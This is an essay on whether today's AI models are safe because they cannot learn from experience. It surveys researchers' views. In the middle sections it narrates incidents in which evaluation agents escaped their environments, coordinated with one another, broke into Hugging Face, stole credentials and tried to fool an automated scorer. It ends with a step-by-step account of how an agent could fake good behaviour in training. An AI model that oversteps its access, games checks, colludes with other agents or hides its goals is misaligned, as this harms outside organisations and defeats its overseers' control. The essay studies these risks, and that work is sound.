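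Sutton has worried about a similar problem from an AI's point of view. He told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn different things, such as one to study Indonesia, and then take what they had learned back into its own mind. He said the AI could not simply read everything in, because the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change or even destroy it. He expects this to become a major security concern. So he thinks a very intelligent system should be careful about giving influence to another mind whose goals it can't inspect, even one that began as a copy of itself. People who are wary of superintelligence could make much the same argument about giving influence to an AI.

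### David Silver

In May 2023, Silver signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that the world should make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so Silver could sign it and continue building powerful agents, as many of the other signatories did.

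In the April 2025 podcast passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that some versions of his approach, in which an agent adjusts its reward to people's feedback, might "be more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today". He added that the field wasn't there yet.

An experiential agent can adapt, which is an advantage over models with frozen weights, but today's language models have an advantage too. Byrnes thinks we can take a chatbot's apparent kindness more or less at face value, with some caveats, because it learned how to behave from human text. An experiential agent would not have learned its behavior that way.

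Silver's argument is harder to apply to the agent planned by Ineffable Intelligence, the company he has since founded. Huang and Lin, whose firm invested in the company, describe its mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence", and its agent is supposed to learn in a simulated world without human data. Such an agent would lack the habits that language models get from human text, and during training it would not see the signs of distress from real people that Silver hoped would correct it. The company could add human feedback later, but by then the agent might be very capable and have goals that nobody had corrected.

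Kahn reports that the company confirmed its new hires in September 2026 but declined to comment further. His article mentions no safety plan. He reads the hiring of Junhyuk Oh, who helped a machine discover its own learning rule, as a sign that the company will try to automate its research. If it succeeds, progress could speed up, and the natural brake that Silver and Sutton hoped for would do little to slow it.

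Byrnes is more frustrated with Silver than with Sutton, because Silver accepts that the problem matters. Byrnes thinks Silver has offered ideas that seem plausible after a few minutes' thought, and begs him to work on safety as hard as he worked on AlphaGo. He adds that if the danger doesn't motivate Silver, he could treat safety as a fascinating unsolved problem in reinforcement learning. The criticism of Silver's effort is harsher than the evidence supports, because Byrnes has no solution either, and Silver's lack of one may only show that the problem is hard. But the technical request is reasonable, since a company that wants to build a superintelligence should be able to say what reward it would give one.

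### Andrew Barto

Barto raised a more immediate concern when he and Sutton won the Turing Award on 5 March 2025. He told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards "is not good engineering practice", and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* includes the quotation and credits both men with the warning, but the words are Barto's, and Sutton told BetaKit the same week that concerns about AI were overblown.

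The two views don't strictly conflict, because Barto was criticising how companies release products and Sutton was dismissing predictions of catastrophe. A person could believe both that companies should test chatbots properly and that AI will not destroy humanity.

Barto wasn't talking about agents that learn throughout their lives, but it would be especially hard to hold them to his standard. Engineers test a bridge before it opens because it will stay more or less the same afterwards. A continual learner keeps changing, so earlier tests of it go out of date.

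Barto is cautiously hopeful about alignment. He told IBM that one would hope reinforcement learning could direct an AI to take on the values of the people using it. Silver and Sutton attempt much the same thing with their two-level reward design. That design alone would not resolve Barto's worry about safeguards, because users can want things that harm other people.

### Khurram Javed and John Carmack

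Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, has said more about what AI can learn than about its dangers, but one of his arguments is relevant to them. He told Sequoia Capital that, if the big world hypothesis is right, no single system could learn everything. His example was that the two largest systems in the world could not fully model each other, since they would be equally complex. He and Sutton therefore expect many minds that share a design but learn different things from different experiences.

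This counts against the picture of one all-knowing machine that outwits everybody, but it is less reassuring about AIs as a group. The European powers in the Americas were rivals and often at war, but their rivalry did not protect the people whose land they took. If every mind had the same design, a flaw in how it handled rewards would appear in all of them.

Javed's argument also suggests that people could not fully predict an agent more complex than themselves, but they may not need to. We trust friends we can't fully predict because we know a few important things about them, such as that they would not hurt us for money. With an AI, the difficulty is establishing such things reliably and being sure they will stay true as it learns.

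Sutton said on the same podcast that Oak Lab's biggest ambition is to build a mind that keeps its knowledge organised while it trains itself, "rather than drifting off into crazy land". This would make an agent more reliable and useful, but not necessarily safe, since an agent can hold consistent and accurate beliefs and still pursue a harmful goal.

John Carmack, who employed Sutton at Keen Technologies until July 2026, has been more explicit about risk. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he did not expect a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority. One reason was that he expected early general AI to need many fast chips with very quick connections between them, so it could not simply escape and run on ordinary computers across the internet.

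This is a sensible argument about systems that need a data centre, since people could keep control in practice by guarding the few buildings where such an AI could run. Oak Lab's plans would weaken the argument. Javed admits that its 20-watt target is impossible with current technology, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. At 20 watts each, 35 agents could run on the power that a single H100 chip can draw.

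## Whether the missing ability to learn makes today's systems safe

The dangers that Carmack and Silver have in mind belong mostly to future machines. Anyone who accepts Sutton's criticism of language models might draw a comforting conclusion about the present ones: if they can't learn from what happens to them, perhaps they can't do much harm. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. General intelligence requires learning that continues while a system is in use.
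2. Language models do not learn in use.
3. So language models are not generally intelligent.
4. So language models are safe.

The first two lines support the third. The fourth needs an extra premise, that only a generally intelligent system can do grave harm, which the argument about learning does not support. In June 2017 NotPetya, a piece of malicious software with no intelligence or ability to learn, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program around the world and shut down factories, port terminals and much of the shipping company Maersk. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

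Someone who wants to keep the conclusion can narrow the premise. People wrote and released NotPetya, so perhaps an AI without general intelligence can do serious damage only when a person directs it. Or perhaps it can do damage on its own but could never take power from people and keep it. Events in 2026 are strong evidence against the first possibility but provide much less evidence about the second.

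### Who believes it

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, comes closest to arguing that today's systems are safe because they can't learn from experience. In May 2024 he wrote on X that before anyone worked urgently on controlling AI much smarter than people, somebody needed the first hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the fear of AI soon becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", and that language models cannot really reason, plan, remember or understand the physical world. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

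The inability to learn is only part of LeCun's complaint about language models, and he does not say that they are harmless. In lecture slides from 2023 he called them uncontrollable. He wants to replace them with systems that plan towards explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, a design that Byrnes has criticised in much the same terms as he criticised Silver and Sutton's. The house cat is also a poor yardstick for danger, because a language model can lack a cat's physical skills and still write a program that breaks into a server.

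Silver and Sutton do not conclude that today's systems are safe because they can't learn from experience. They argue that systems trained on human data will not surpass people, which is a claim about ability, not safety. Silver has even suggested that an agent able to adapt might be safer than what we have now. Sutton is as calm about the far more capable agents he hopes to build as he is about language models, so his calm can't depend on what language models lack. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, also thinks continuous learning is one of the last missing pieces. But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he too was talking about limits on what models can do.

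Ilya Sutskever accepts much of the argument about learning but still worries about powerful AI. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He also said that even a human being is not an "AGI" in the usual sense, because people know rather little and rely on continual learning. He imagined a system like an exceptionally gifted 15-year-old that would go out into the economy and learn each job, and he expected one in 5 to 20 years. He said that the whole problem with such AI is its power, and that capping the power of the strongest systems would help. In his view, then, today's systems' inability to learn this way only delays the danger, and he is among the people trying to build systems that can.

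### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software by asking each agent to break into a target program using one particular weakness. The tests ran in closed environments, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents got onto the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

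OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

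The trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, a case of specification gaming on an unusual scale. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read a paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They then spent much of their effort trying to learn about that scorer and fool it. Wijk and colleagues used software to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting their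 answers.

None of this looks like malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and carried on. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another noticed that it could delete running Hugging Face machines and wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

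The break-in is strong evidence that an AI can attack a real company without a person directing it to. It did far less damage than NotPetya, so it doesn't show that such an AI would do grave harm. However, the agent that held back could have done more damage. It was limited by its own restraint, which is a different kind of protection from a lack of ability.

### Were the models learning at the time?

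The break-in is relevant to the argument about learning only if the models had the gap that Sutton describes, and they almost certainly did. The attack came from evaluation runs, which ordinarily test a model without training it, so the weights would have stayed frozen. OpenAI may have been training related models at the same time, since it did not stop all such training until 25 July, but that was separate from the runs that attacked Hugging Face.

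The weights had changed before July, and this seems to have contributed. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the shared service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The research model did some of its training during this time.

OpenAI later searched the model's written reasoning from training and found that it had probed systems outside the task more often as one of the runs went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kinds became much more common. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as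 of security.

OpenAI is the only source for this part of the account, because training was outside the scope of the external investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour goes back to particular reinforcement learning runs. If OpenAI is right, the models learned from their own experience during training, and one thing they learned was to look for ways around obstacles.

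The agents also learned during the attack in the looser sense that Silver and Sutton's paper allows, by adapting within their context windows and saving notes. Because they shared the notes, the group could learn things that a single agent could not, including lessons from a mistake that ends an agent's run. One agent volunteered to test whether it could force its own environment to restart, and its run ended permanently. Within minutes the others were posting warnings not to repeat the test, and they became more careful.

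Some of this knowledge lasted longer than the agents that discovered it. The agent that founded the main board passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing budget left. Another set up a personal inbox to avoid searching a crowded list of messages, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

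This is a problem for the view that language models are safe because they can't learn. If shared notes count as learning, language models can learn in use, and the second line of the argument is false. If only changes to the weights count, the system that broke into a company on its own initiative could not learn, so being unable to learn did not make it safe.

### Other incidents and the pauses

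Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. These were evaluations too, so the weights were probably frozen.

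On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability, the top level in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach this level without learning while in use. It qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

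OpenAI also interrupted its own work several times. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then halted other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

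These decisions show that OpenAI did not consider its models' inability to learn during use a sufficient safeguard. But a company may also pause because regulators and customers are watching, so the decisions don't establish how dangerous the models were.

Frozen weights make a pause easier. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away the weights, although it found and shut down another version on 29 July. Agents that had each gone on learning separately would be much harder to withdraw. Easier withdrawal is a safety advantage of today's systems, but it helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. An internal team saw agents using the message board in May. In June, staff traced an alert to an evaluation that was using the board and decided not to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not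 grasp how significant the messages were.

### The case for reassurance

Evidence of what today's agents can't do is a better reason for reassurance than the general premise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are only early evidence, but they suggest that a system can be very good at tasks with a clear endpoint and still be poor at judging which findings are worth having, a skill that researchers acquire over years.

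Wijk and colleagues had a similar experience in their own investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart and invented differences between two datasets. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

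Work that takes months is especially hard for a system that can't learn from its errors. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each working day without a serious mistake, and never improves, its chance of getting through 60 working days without one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A person who starts at the same rate would usually improve after the first few mistakes. Taking over a company or a country would presumably be work of this kind, involving many unfamiliar people and institutions and few chances to start again.

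A break-in is different, because one success is enough. If each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of finding a way in, and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But a group of unreliable agents can still be dangerous wherever failed attempts have few consequences, and an agent that succeeds can tell the others how.

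The July attack also shows how fragile such a group can be. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. All eleven agents that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators had stopped by then. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Much of the group's know-how was evidently in the coordinators' context windows, but the rest remained. On 19 July agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

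OpenAI adds that the conditions were unusual. In its preliminary tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made when it already knew what to look for, but they are a reason to think customers were in much less danger than Hugging Face. That safety came from instructions and monitoring, not from the models' inability to learn.

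Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, cheating might have meant a single agent altering a test so that it passed. She writes that, compared with that, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She fears that such a group could recruit each new model the company trains, while the company hands more and more of its work to the models.

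This is a personal judgement, and a commenter asked how a takeover would work when most of the obvious means would not be available in six months. But her scenario is relevant here because it doesn't require any model to learn in use. Instead, the company trains a better model every few months. The scenario does require agents to keep a secret for a long time, and the July agents barely tried to hide from people. They mostly tried to fool the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked records they had made while practising.

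### Habits learned from human text

Byrnes takes some comfort about present models from how pretraining works, not from their missing ability to learn. When the next letter in a pretraining document is "a", training makes the network more likely to write "a" in the same situation. Pretraining therefore turns observations of what people did directly into a tendency to do the same.

People copy others only if they want to, whereas a pretrained model copies without wanting anything. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if they admire a skateboarder, and less likely if they despise one. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make them care about others, so a model that copies human writing picks up a good deal of ordinary decency that an agent that learned only from rewards would lack.

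The protection that models get from learning human habits is incomplete, since people also write down lies and threats, and it shrinks as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In April 2025 Byrnes thought that language models' abilities still came overwhelmingly from pretraining, but he already saw small but growing amounts of sociopathic behaviour as reinforcement learning contributed more. By November Sutskever believed, based on what he said people wrote on Twitter, that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He also thought reinforcement learning taught models relatively little for the computing power it used, so its share of computing power may overstate how far it has displaced human habits.

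Byrnes would expect OpenAI's finding that some kinds of misconduct increased during training, but the July agents still had some human scruples. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, worried that this might amount to manipulating a real person, and asked the other agents for their consent. Wijk and colleagues describe this as a case where ethical constraints stopped the agents. They also saw agents apologise for false alarms and risk their own tasks to help the group, though this generosity did not extend to Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which models worked in teams, so it may not come from human text.

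Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also finds pretraining somewhat reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He puts the chance that pretraining alone will produce a catastrophically misaligned model at 1–5%, down from the 5–10% he gave at the start of 2024. His reason is that networks trained only to predict text have remained predictors, without goals of their own, even as developers have made them much larger.

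Hubinger worries more about what reinforcement learning adds. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and training might bring out a harmful one, because that character happens to score well. In 2024 he gave this a 10–15% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 20–25% to the danger he still considers the most serious, which is a large amount of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. His example is an AI that runs a company:

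1. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any long-term goal, so the training rewards the AI for pursuing them.
2. With enough of this training, the model stops being a collection of imitated characters and becomes a single agent with lasting goals.
3. An agent with lasting goals has a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers leave those goals alone.
4. Once it behaves well whatever its goals are, the reward can no longer correct them, and they can drift anywhere.

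When Hubinger wrote this, he thought developers had barely encountered the problem, because they did little training on long tasks. The July attack came about eight months later and only partly resembles what he describes. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators sorted, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, which looks like the resource-seeking he expects. But they were all trying to pass a test, and their runs lasted days. Most of their misconduct was also visible in their reasoning. Hubinger would call that the easy version of the problem, because developers who can see bad reasoning can train against it.

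Hubinger's forecast applies more directly to the agents Silver and Sutton want to build. A health assistant rewarded for a user's progress over many months would get the long-horizon training he considers most dangerous.
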